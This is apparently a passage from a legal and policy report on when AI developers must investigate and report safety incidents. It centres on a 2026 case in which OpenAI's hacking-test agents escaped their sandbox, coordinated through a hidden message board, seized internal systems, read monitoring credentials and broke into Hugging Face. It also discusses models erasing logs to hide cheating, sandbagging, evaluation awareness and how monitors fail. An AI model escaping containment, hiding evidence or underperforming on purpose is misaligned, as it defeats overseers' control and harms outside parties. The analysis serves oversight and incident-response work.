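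Firms do not need proof before they report. The Commission urges them to report if in doubt, and a firm can report a product while denying that anything is wrong with it. When information suggests that a product may have caused a death or a very severe injury, the firm must report unless it has investigated and concluded that the information is not reportable.

Firms should judge whether a risk is unreasonable by considerations close to Hand's: how useful the product is, how many people face the risk, how severe and likely an injury is, and whether the firm could remove the hazard. A sharp knife is not defective, because its sharpness makes it useful. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a model that is good at finding security flaws, though it would be less persuasive if the model used that skill on a company nobody had asked it to test.

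In March 2026, the bicycle-parts maker Shimano agreed to pay $11.5 million to settle charges that it had reported a problem with its cranksets too late. CPSC's *Shimano Agrees to Pay $11.5 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) describes thousands of warranty claims and dozens of injury reports that the company received between 2013 and 2022. During those years, Shimano made nine rounds of manufacturing and design changes to stop the parts from separating. These changes probably made the cranksets safer, but they also suggested that Shimano understood the problem. An AI developer that repeatedly patches a test environment after models escape from it would create similar evidence that it understood the problem. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) describes a larger penalty in a case about treadmills.

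Part 1115 applies to consumer products that a firm has distributed, so it does not cover a model that is still in testing. It is unclear whether the rule would cover a released chatbot. Its deadlines are still a useful benchmark for how long a company can reasonably take to investigate a possible safety problem.

### Directors and red flags

Directors rarely see individual alerts, but they can be liable if the company has no way of telling them about serious ones. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*), and so is Anthropic, so Delaware's courts decide what duties the directors owe each company.

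The leading case is *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court settled the test. Directors breach their duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In either case, they must have known that they were not doing their job. This is much harder for a plaintiff to prove than negligence, for which an honest mistake can be enough.

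Shareholders nearly always lost these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice cream company Blue Bell. In 2015, listeria bacteria in its products caused an outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received positive listeria tests from the company's plants over several years, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The company pointed out that government inspectors visited regularly and that managers had a safety programme. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream, and the board appeared to have made no effort of its own to monitor food safety.

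The *Boeing* decision of 2021 went further, because it covered red flags that had reached the board. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia the following March, killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and that after the first crash it accepted managers' assurances and put off its own investigation. The Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the claims against the directors to proceed on both branches of the test, and treated the first crash as a red flag that the board had ignored. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing and not to the victims' families, because directors owe this duty to the company. For the same reason, Hugging Face could not have used this rule against OpenAI's board.

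In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court extended a similar duty to officers. An officer must watch for red flags within their own area and report serious ones upward. A head of security who knew about repeated escapes and kept quiet might therefore risk personal liability, again only if they acted in bad faith.

An AI developer's directors could argue that these cases concern breaches of law, whereas unusual model behaviour is a business risk. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to manage business risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because the company had not itself broken the law. The argument would be weaker for OpenAI because its own models broke into someone else's computers in July 2026, whereas the SolarWinds intruders were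 outside criminals.

OpenAI has a board-level reporting system. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security practices, and OpenAI says the committee oversaw the review of the Hugging Face incident. A claim that the board had no reporting system would therefore be hard to win. A claim that it ignored red flags would depend on what reached the committee and when.

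### Keeping the records

A company can't investigate properly without records, and after a serious event it may have reason to keep fewer of them. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, which can be long before anyone files one. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment case in which a bank had lost emails, a federal judge held that a company must then suspend its routine deletion of documents and tell staff to keep what is relevant. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if electronic records are permanently lost because a company did not take reasonable steps to keep them. The most severe penalties, such as telling a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, apply only if the company intended to deprive its opponent of them.

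After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI received written notice that a lawsuit was possible. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published a letter of 3 August in which the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material. These included records of how the company became aware of the intrusion, complaints about inadequate safeguards in testing, and notes that a model appeared to have left for later versions of itself. The attorneys general warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to sanctions if litigation followed. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. The duty to preserve evidence probably began before the letter, because OpenAI knew by 20 July that its models had probably broken into another company, which made a lawsuit easy to foresee.

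AI models can interfere with the evidence an investigation needs. OpenAI found that during training its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from graders. A developer should therefore keep copies of logs where its models can't reach them. The model is also evidence, because investigators may want to run it again. OpenAI put the affected versions in restricted storage instead of deleting them.

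Containing an incident can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt a compromised service in early July, it erased the message board the agents had been using, but it had first preserved the old service's storage. On 20 July its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories (storage areas) used for messages. These steps were necessary to stop the agents, but an investigator would want each item recorded first.

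The duty to preserve records does not require a company to create them. A developer that never logged its tests would have no logs to preserve, though a court might find it negligent for another reason.

Companies sometimes avoid investigating because the findings could be used against them. American law reduces this fear in two ways. Confidential communications between a company and its lawyers are generally privileged, and this privilege can extend to experts helping the lawyers, as the security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI's outside counsel. The other side in a lawsuit can still obtain the underlying facts, such as logs. Courts also generally refuse to accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so a company does not harm its case by fixing the problem.

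### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

The intrusion came out of a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop its released models from hacking, because it wanted to know the most that the models could do. The test was supposed to run in isolation from the internet. OpenAI published a technical report in August with a timeline, which gives these main events:

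| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left the first message for other agents in a shared software service |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and message-board activity |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the software service |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the test and let it run |
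| 5 July | After the service crashed, responders found that agents had taken it over, and opened a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered its systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
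| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, looking for answers to the test. OpenAI reconstructed much of this afterwards, so an event's date is often earlier than the date anyone at the company learned of it.

### Late May: staff notice internet access

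The internal team had seen agents reach the internet and leave messages for one another, both of which their environment was meant to prevent. This was more than enough for inquiry notice. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the internet. That is probably right in law, since the team's knowledge would normally count as the company's, but it doesn't mean that anyone with the authority to change the tests had heard.

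Because the isolation had already failed, negligence law would probably have required somebody to find out what the agents had done online. Reading the relevant transcripts would have been a small burden compared with the damage that a model capable of hacking could do. A diligent reader might also have learned that on 26 May agents had used other people's exposed login credentials to create repositories on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but the episode would have shown that agents were using outside accounts without permission.

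If Part 1115 had applied, the information should have reached a responsible person by 2 June, and the ten working days for investigation would have ended on 16 June, more than three weeks before the intrusion. Delaware law would not have required the directors to do anything, because nothing suggests that the matter had reached them. There was also no obvious lawsuit to preserve evidence for, since nobody outside the company was known to have been harmed.

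### 27 June: on-call staff let the test run

On 27 June the monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning of the internal network. The on-call staff investigated and traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The alert was more serious than it looked. A security tool that detects hacking during a hacking test may only be detecting the test, and the responders found an explanation that fitted. But their explanation included the unusual fact that agents in separate runs were cooperating through a service provided for installing software. An internal team had noticed the same behaviour a month earlier. Someone who knew about both observations would have had good reason to think the problem was persistent and growing.

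The strongest criticism under negligence law is therefore that the staff did not ask the safety researchers what the messages meant. Asking would have taken an email and a few hours' work, and the run could have continued in the meantime. A fuller inquiry would probably have found that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before. Nobody found this until the service crashed, eight days after the alert.

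Part 1115 would have given less protection in this case. The alert came on a Saturday, and ten working days from the following Monday, leaving out the Independence Day holiday, ended on 13 July, the last day of the intrusion. The extra five days for the information to reach senior management would have extended the period to 20 July. The Commission expects firms to be "reasonably expeditious", and a security team normally works in hours, but an investigation that used all the time allowed would have been too late. These limits were designed for consumer products such as cranksets and treadmills, and they are too long for AI agents that can break into a company over a weekend.

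### Early July: an incident with a narrow investigation

On 5 July, by contrast, responders found an unauthorised account and signs that the agents had administrator control of the service. They opened a formal incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next they closed the routes the agents had used, and on 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's developer. The staff met the basic duty to investigate promptly. They also preserved the old storage, although no lawsuit was yet expected.

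The investigation seems to have concentrated on how the agents had got in. OpenAI said in its shorter account of the incident that the wider implications for containment and alignment were not yet understood. The leaders handling the incident did not realise that a message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although the internal team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July.

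An investigator who asked why the agents had done this would have had more reason to expect a repeat. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and the agents rarely gave up. Those 198 tasks later made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the rebuilt message board. Repairing the software service left the agents with the same unsolved tasks, so they still had a reason to look for answers elsewhere.

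Negligence law would have required a broader inquiry by this point, because *P* had risen sharply. The chance that agents that had escaped once would do so again was not remote. At the least, OpenAI could have watched the resumed tests more closely, using the system that automatically reviews what a model is doing in its released products. OpenAI later ran that system on a sample of the agents' work from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A developer measuring a model's hacking abilities can disable the filters that make it refuse to hack and still run a monitor that only alerts staff.

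Directors are harder to criticise. A takeover of internal infrastructure by the company's own models is arguably serious enough to report to a board committee, but a *Caremark* claim would need evidence that directors knew and chose to do nothing, or that they had no system for finding out. If the leaders running the response did not understand the problem, directors probably didn't either. The position changed after 21 July. If the board had done nothing about the intrusion, it would have been in a weak position when another model reached the live internet in September, much as Boeing's directors were after the second crash. But OpenAI's directors could point to the committee's briefings and the changes the company made.

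### 11 to 21 July: the intrusion and its discovery

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the intrusion while it was happening. No new alert reached the response team between the resumption of the tests and 19 July, so whether the company should have been investigating depends on the earlier signs and on how closely it should have been watching.

Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July was another warning sign, this time from outside OpenAI. The next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether its data had been affected, as a customer normally would. It would also have been natural to ask whether OpenAI's own agents were involved, since Hugging Face had described an intrusion by an AI agent and OpenAI had been running hacking agents that had repeatedly escaped their environment. Somebody who knew about the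 events of May, June and early July would probably have checked the company's own network records that day, but anyone who had read only the announcement would have had little reason to.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC and concerned unusual activity on the internal network. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, and in the five and a half hours between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. By the end of the day OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

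This last inquiry would meet any of the standards. OpenAI found a probable cause about a day after an unexplained alert, then told the victim that same day and the public the next. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and did not mention the signs from May and June.

### Judging OpenAI by what it knew

In its August report OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote more bluntly that the company had missed warning signs and failed to act on them. A plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI should have responded earlier, not only that it could have. California, which sued OpenAI in November, has taken that position and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues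 OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Hindsight makes such claims look more convincing than they are. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking volunteers about a city that could have paid for flood protection. Three-quarters of those who judged the decision in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of those who were told that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent not to pay. People who read OpenAI's timeline also know the outcome, so they know which three or four signs to pick out. The staff saw those signs among a great many other alerts, most of which led nowhere.

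OpenAI can also point out that its agents used a previously unknown flaw in July, different from the one staff had just repaired. It described the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and told CBS News that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That would help OpenAI in court, though *The T.J. Hooper* shows that it might not be enough.

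These arguments work well against the claim that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face, but less well against the claim that it should have looked harder. Negligence law generally requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the specific victim or method. In both May and June, staff had also confirmed that agents were doing something their environment was meant to prevent, so the number of false alarms elsewhere is a weak excuse.

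The on-call decision of 27 June is therefore the easiest to defend, since the staff looked, found a plausible cause and apparently did not know about May. The failure to pass on what the team had seen in May is harder to defend, and OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July, before it understood why agents had taken over its own systems, is the hardest. A court could disagree with any of these assessments, particularly if internal documents show that the responders considered the wider risk and had reasons for discounting it.

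In response, OpenAI plans to decide in advance which events must go to senior staff. It is writing triggers, graded by severity, that include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and it will specify who can pause a test. According to Metz and Stone, researchers and security engineers will also be paged automatically when a model does something dangerous or misaligned. Under such rules, both the May observation and the June alert should have gone to senior staff, whatever the person on duty thought of them.

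Written triggers also make it easier to judge the company's conduct fairly, because a court or regulator can check whether staff followed the rule at the time instead of guessing what they should have predicted. But models try to escape so often in adversarial tests that a trigger covering every attempt would send thousands of reports to senior staff, who would soon stop reading them. A trigger limited to successful escapes would produce a manageable number of reports, and would have been enough in late May.

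## How strong the evidence must be before it counts

Engineers investigating a warning sign may conclude that a model probably reached an outside server, or that it might be able to help someone make a weapon, and expect to need weeks more to be sure. Whether the company can wait that long depends on how much evidence the duty requires. Regulators of medicines and chemicals faced this problem decades ago, because harm from a drug or pollutant can take years to prove, and they have seldom let companies wait for proof.

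### A few reports of lost smell

Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a cold remedy containing zinc that people sprayed or dabbed inside the nose. Between 1999 and 2003, the company sold millions of Zicam products and received between 12 and 23 reports that users had lost their sense of smell. *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (Brecher, 2012) traces the early reports to three researchers. Two had each seen one such patient and pointed Matrixx to older studies that linked zinc in the nose to loss of smell. The third, Bruce Jafek of the University of Colorado, told a medical society about ten users who had felt an immediate, severe burning and then lost their smell. Matrixx refused to let him name Zicam in his presentation.

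On 23 October 2003, company officers denied that Matrixx faced any litigation. That same day, the company received the papers in the first lawsuit over loss of smell. In January 2004, when a news agency reported a possible link between Zicam and loss of smell, Matrixx called the allegations "completely unfounded and misleading", although it had never studied the question. A week later *Good Morning America* covered the story, and the share price fell from $13.05 to $9.94. Within two weeks Matrixx conceded that there was too little evidence to say whether Zicam affected smell.

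Investors who had bought shares in the meantime sued for fraud. A trial court dismissed the case because Matrixx had not known of a statistically significant number of reports. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5 percent of the time. Other courts had used the same test. Carter-Wallace, which made the epilepsy drug Felbatol, received its first report of a death in January 1994 and told investors in August, after ten deaths. A federal appeals court held that the company had no duty to tell them sooner.

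A significance test is appealing because colds alone can take away people's sense of smell, and a dozen coincidental cases among millions of users would not be surprising. But Matrixx could not have run a proper one on its reports, since it had no comparison group and did not know how many users had lost their smell without reporting it.

In March 2011 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the statistical significance test, reasoning that doctors and the FDA often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might too. Reports of harm were still not enough by themselves. The Court required "something more", which could come from the "source, content, and context of the reports", according to the extract in PharmTech's *Matrixx Zicam Verdict*. In this case, medical researchers had supplied the reports, and earlier studies offered a biological explanation.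 Zicam also brought in 70 percent of Matrixx's sales, and people with a cold could easily choose another remedy.

The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue, so the investors still had to prove fraud. Securities law did not require Matrixx to publish every complaint, but the company had told the market that the fears were baseless. The FDA warned consumers to stop using the product in 2009, five years after the first public reports, according to OINDPnews' *US Supreme Court rules against Matrixx in Zicam case* (2011).

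Brecher thought the decision right on its facts but criticised its "something more" standard as too vague to apply. Companies that cannot tell which reports matter may disclose all of them, which makes it harder for investors to find the important ones. That is a fair objection to the standard as a guide for lawyers, but a fixed 5 percent threshold for statistical significance would have let Matrixx ignore reports from three specialists and a plausible mechanism.

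By the same reasoning, a developer could not dismiss three complaints about its hotel front-desk model merely because there were only three. One complaint from a security researcher who could show how the model had leaked a guest's passport scan would outweigh a hundred vague complaints about odd behaviour.

### A "reasonable possibility" in drug trials

For drugs still in trials, US regulations define more exactly how much evidence is enough. The rule is section 312.32 of Title 21, *IND safety reporting*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. (IND stands for investigational new drug.) An "adverse event" is anything medically bad that happens to a person taking the drug, whatever the cause. An "adverse reaction" is an event that the drug caused. A "suspected adverse reaction" falls between the two and requires a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the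 event, which the rule defines as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship".

The company running the trial (the sponsor) must report a suspected adverse reaction to the FDA if it is serious and unexpected. A reaction is unexpected if the safety information the sponsor gives the trial's doctors does not list it at that severity. A warning that similar drugs have caused the reaction does not make it expected.

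The number of cases the sponsor needs depends on what else could explain them. One is enough for a rare condition that drugs are well known to cause, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. One or a few may be enough for an event that is not usually linked to drugs but is rare in people like those in the trial, such as a ruptured tendon. For events that are common among the patients, such as heart attacks in elderly people, the sponsor has to show that they happen more often in the group taking the drug.

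This applies well to AI. If the hotel model emails a guest's passport scan to a stranger, one case is enough to suspect the model, because hardly anything else would explain it. If it tells a guest the wrong check-out time, the developer would want to know whether it makes that mistake more often than human clerks do.

Sponsors must also report findings from animals or laboratory dishes that "suggest a significant risk in humans", such as signs that the drug causes cancer or birth defects. The duty applies even if the drug has not harmed anyone and somebody else did the study. The equivalent for an AI developer is a finding from a simulated environment, like the break-ins at mock-up hotels. A developer following the drug rule could not dismiss that result just because the hotels were fake. But it could still consider how closely they resembled real ones, much as a sponsor considers whether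 a drug damaged an animal's organs at close to the expected human dose.

The sponsor must report within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies. A sponsor could exploit this by delaying that decision, so the rule also requires it to review and investigate all safety information promptly. For an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction, the sponsor must report within seven days of first receiving the information, which leaves much less room for delay.

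Each report must also identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them. A similar requirement might have helped OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 find what their colleagues had seen in May.

Under the rule, a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm. This makes early reporting easier, because sponsors can report a possible link and still argue that the drug is safe.

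### DuPont and the rule for chemicals

Since 1977, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) has required companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that an industrial chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The consumer product rule on defects uses the same phrase.

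In September 1977 EPA proposed a lower threshold, under which companies would report information that "may suggest" a substantial risk. Many commenters questioned its power to demand this, and EPA dropped the words from its final 1978 policy statement (copy in EPA 2015). The agency stressed, however, that reasonable support is not conclusive proof and normally comes earlier.

Later guidance in the Federal Register (2003), the US government's official journal, explains the standard in more detail. The evidence need not establish the size of the risk, but it should "reliably ascribe the effect to the chemical". Companies should report preliminary results from unfinished studies where appropriate. A single cancer or death can be reportable if the evidence strongly implicates one chemical or a few. Weaker signs can become reportable in combination. For example, dizziness among exposed workers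 could become reportable once early experiments show that the chemical affects the nervous system. The company normally has 30 calendar days to report. The statute binds companies but the guidance does not, as EPA acknowledges in its published answers to their questions.

Severity also matters. For the most serious health effects, a company must report even without evidence that many people have been exposed, because it is enough that the chemical is on the market. It also cannot weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the risk when deciding whether to report. The consumer product rule is more lenient on this point, because a product's usefulness counts in deciding whether its risk is unreasonable.

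The best-known case under section 8(e) concerns PFOA, a chemical that DuPont had used since 1951 in connection with Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. EPA (2013) published its enforcement staff's memo explaining the case. In 1981 DuPont obtained blood data showing that PFOA had passed from pregnant workers to their babies. When EPA asked DuPont in 1997 for known toxicological information about PFOA, the company left out these results. EPA learned of them in March 2001 only because Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action over contaminated drinking water, sent it the documents. The documents also indicated that DuPont had known since 1987 that tap water in nearby homes exceeded the company's own guideline of one part per billion.

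After EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004, Bilott sent blood results for twelve local residents, whose PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with an average of about 5 in the general population. DuPont also handed over 41 boxes of documents, in which EPA found three unreported rat studies. The final settlement covered eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e).

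DuPont argued that the 1981 results merely confirmed similar animal data it had already given EPA, and that they were not conclusive evidence of a substantial risk. The guidance does exempt information that only duplicates a well-established effect. But EPA had never had human evidence that PFOA passed from mother to fetus, and it considered the 1981 data highly significant for that reason. An AI developer could make the same mistake. If it has told a regulator that its model escapes from simulated sandboxes, its staff may think the first escape from a real one adds nothing new, whereas the regulator may learn from it that the simulations predicted real behaviour.

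In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a fine of $10.25 million and spend $6.25 million on environmental and educational projects, without admitting liability, the Los Angeles Times reported at the time. It was the largest civil administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained. But EPA calculated that the theoretical maximum for the 1981 data alone was $183.8 million, because each day DuPont failed to report the data, over nearly twenty years, counted as a violation.

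EPA settled for much less because it might have lost in court. A judge could have decided that DuPont's silence had not directly disrupted the agency's work, which would have cut the maximum for that count to about $6.1 million. A judge could also have limited the penalty to the last five years, or about $16.6 million. No judge decided whether the data met the standard, so the case is better evidence of how EPA reads the law than of how a court would.

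The case led companies to send EPA significantly more reports after the first complaint, including useful information that fell below the legal threshold. EPA also based later orders about drinking water near the plant partly on information it gathered through the case.

### How much one alert proves

Phrases such as "reasonable possibility" and "reasonably supports" are not defined as percentages. An AI developer can estimate the probability that a warning sign is real better than Matrixx could, because it knows how many runs it monitors and can measure how often its monitor makes mistakes. The following numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor.

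Suppose a developer monitors a million runs, of which 100 are serious. The monitor flags 90 percent of the serious runs and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. That is 90 serious runs and about 5,000 harmless ones, so a flagged run has about a 2 percent chance of being serious. A second, independent monitor with the same error rates would flag 81 of those 90 serious runs and about 25 of the 5,000 harmless ones, so a run that both monitors flag has about a 76 percent chance of being serious.

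| Runs considered | Serious | Harmless | Chance that a run is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by one monitor | 90 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| Flagged by two independent monitors | 81 | about 25 | about 76% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a real problem by how much likelier a flag is in a serious run than in a harmless one:

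odds after a flag = odds before × (0.9 ÷ 0.005) = odds before × 180

The odds start at about 1 to 10,000. One flag raises them to about 1 to 56, and a second raises them to a little over 3 to 1. Each flag multiplies the odds by about 180, but the odds are still low after the first because they started so low.

A 2 percent chance is enough to justify reading the transcript. At $10 each, people could read all 5,090 flagged transcripts for about $51,000 and find 90 serious runs. But a 2 percent chance would be a poor basis for telling a regulator that something had happened, since 98 of every 100 such reports would be wrong. At 76 percent, the developer would meet the drug rule's "reasonable possibility" standard and probably the "reasonable belief" standard that some AI laws mention. It should not ignore every run with a single flag, however, because reading only the runs that both monitors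 flagged would miss 19 of the 100 serious ones.

The number of serious runs is the hardest figure to know. If there were 10 in a million instead of 100, the chance of a real problem would be 0.2 percent after one flag and about 24 percent after two. In Anthropic's search of its transcripts, the first scan had an even lower yield.

### Flags with a shared cause

The second flag adds this much evidence only if the monitors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Monitors often make mistakes on the same runs. If the hotel test uses a made-up web address that looks real, for example, the address may well mislead both monitors reading the transcript. If the second monitor flags 40 percent of the harmless runs that the first one flagged, about 2,000 harmless runs will have two flags, alongside the 81 serious ones. The chance that a run with two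 flags is serious then falls from 76 percent to about 4 percent.

Showing the same transcript to the same model twice would add even less. A network log of traffic leaving the sandbox would add much more, because a misleading address in the transcript would not change what the log records. Developers therefore gain more from monitors that use different kinds of evidence than from several that use the same transcript.

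Human reports can share a cause too. By April 2004, two months after the *Good Morning America* broadcast, there were more than 165 known cases of lost smell among Zicam users. Publicity leads people to report injuries they had kept to themselves, but it also leads people to blame a product for harm caused by a cold. So 165 reports after the broadcast were not eight times as convincing as 20 before it.

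Flags that share a cause count for less only while the developer is unsure whether they are false alarms. Once staff have confirmed that a model escaped twice, a shared cause is more worrying than separate causes, because the same weakness is still there.

### Test scores and models that suspect a test

Evaluations raise a different problem, because every measurement has an error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hotel developer has decided that a model able to break into 70 percent of booking systems needs stricter safeguards. The model breaks into 30 of 50 mock-ups, or 60 percent. With only 50 attempts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent. The developer has no evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, but cannot rule it out. If the model broke into 300 of 500 mock-ups, the margin would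 shrink to about 4 points, and the developer could be fairly confident that the true rate on such systems was below 70 percent.

More tests do not remove every error. The mock-ups may be harder or easier than real systems, and a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the same model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses both problems. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and if the scores leave doubt, its Safety Advisory Group can ask for further evidence, such as laboratory studies. OpenAI also commits to starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has.

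A test is also less informative if the model suspects it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that models behaved covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated. A clean result may therefore reflect the model's suspicion as much as its usual behaviour. Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that takes a sandbox for a game may break rules it would follow elsewhere.

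A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI proposes either to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. In the hotel example, a tester might find signs of deliberate failure in 8 of the 20 failed break-ins. Counting those 8 as successes would raise the score from 60 to 76 percent, above the threshold.

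### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers have sometimes added safeguards on less evidence than any of the older rules require for a report, as OpenAI did in its "cannot rule out" decisions. In July 2025 it applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

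Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. Its policy then set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter protections than the last. The third level, ASL-3, added defences against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. But the model had done clearly better than its predecessor in key tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and applied it as a precaution.

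One of Anthropic's tests shows why the evidence was hard to interpret. Volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using a version of Opus 4 without its safeguards and others using only the internet. The first group scored 63 percent on average and the second 25 percent, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. The first group's average was about two and a half times as high, but if both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3, which would be fairly reassuring, or as high as 6.3.

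"Cannot rule out" is close to the "may suggest" standard that EPA abandoned in 1978. It is easier to defend as a trigger for safeguards than for reports. A developer that adds unnecessary safeguards bears much of the burden itself and can relax them later, although the model will refuse some users' legitimate questions about biology in the meantime. A duty to report on the same evidence could overwhelm a regulator with reports that mean very little, and the regulator might have no way to tell which ones to read.

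The standard also becomes less useful as models improve. A developer can rule out danger when a model fails the tests, but once its models pass most of them, it may be unable to rule out danger for any model it builds, whether or not the danger is real. Anthropic seems to have been approaching this point by February 2026. According to EgoistAI's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out confidently.

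Anthropic changed its approach the same month, publishing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy tied each capability level to a set of safeguards and promised a pause if the company could not put them in place in time. Anthropic had hoped that fixed thresholds would show the whole industry when to act. Instead, models came close to thresholds without anyone being able to say for certain whether they had crossed them, a situation Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity" (quoted in *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*). The possibility that a model had crossed a threshold was enough for Anthropic to protect its own model, but it gave other companies and governments little reason to follow.

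The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, makes published Risk Reports central, sets rules for external review, and moves the notes on ASLs to an appendix. Anthropic still uses some thresholds, and in April it clarified its definition of the AI research threshold after readers found the wording unclear.

In a Risk Report, a company can describe uncertain evidence more honestly than a yes-or-no threshold allows, because it can explain how likely it thinks each danger is and what reduces that danger. But a Risk Report is harder to enforce. Under the old policy, an outsider who learned that Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold knew which safeguards to expect. An outsider reading a Risk Report has to judge whether the argument is sound, and will often depend on the external reviewers, who may see evidence the company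 does not publish.

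## Which AI incidents must be reported to the authorities, and how fast

A company is legally required to report an event only if the event fits a definition, however strong the company's evidence. Three laws contain such definitions for developers of the most powerful AI models: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; and the European Union's AI Act. Each sets a deadline for reporting, but the laws use different wording for when the reporting period starts.

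### Four kinds of critical safety incident in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

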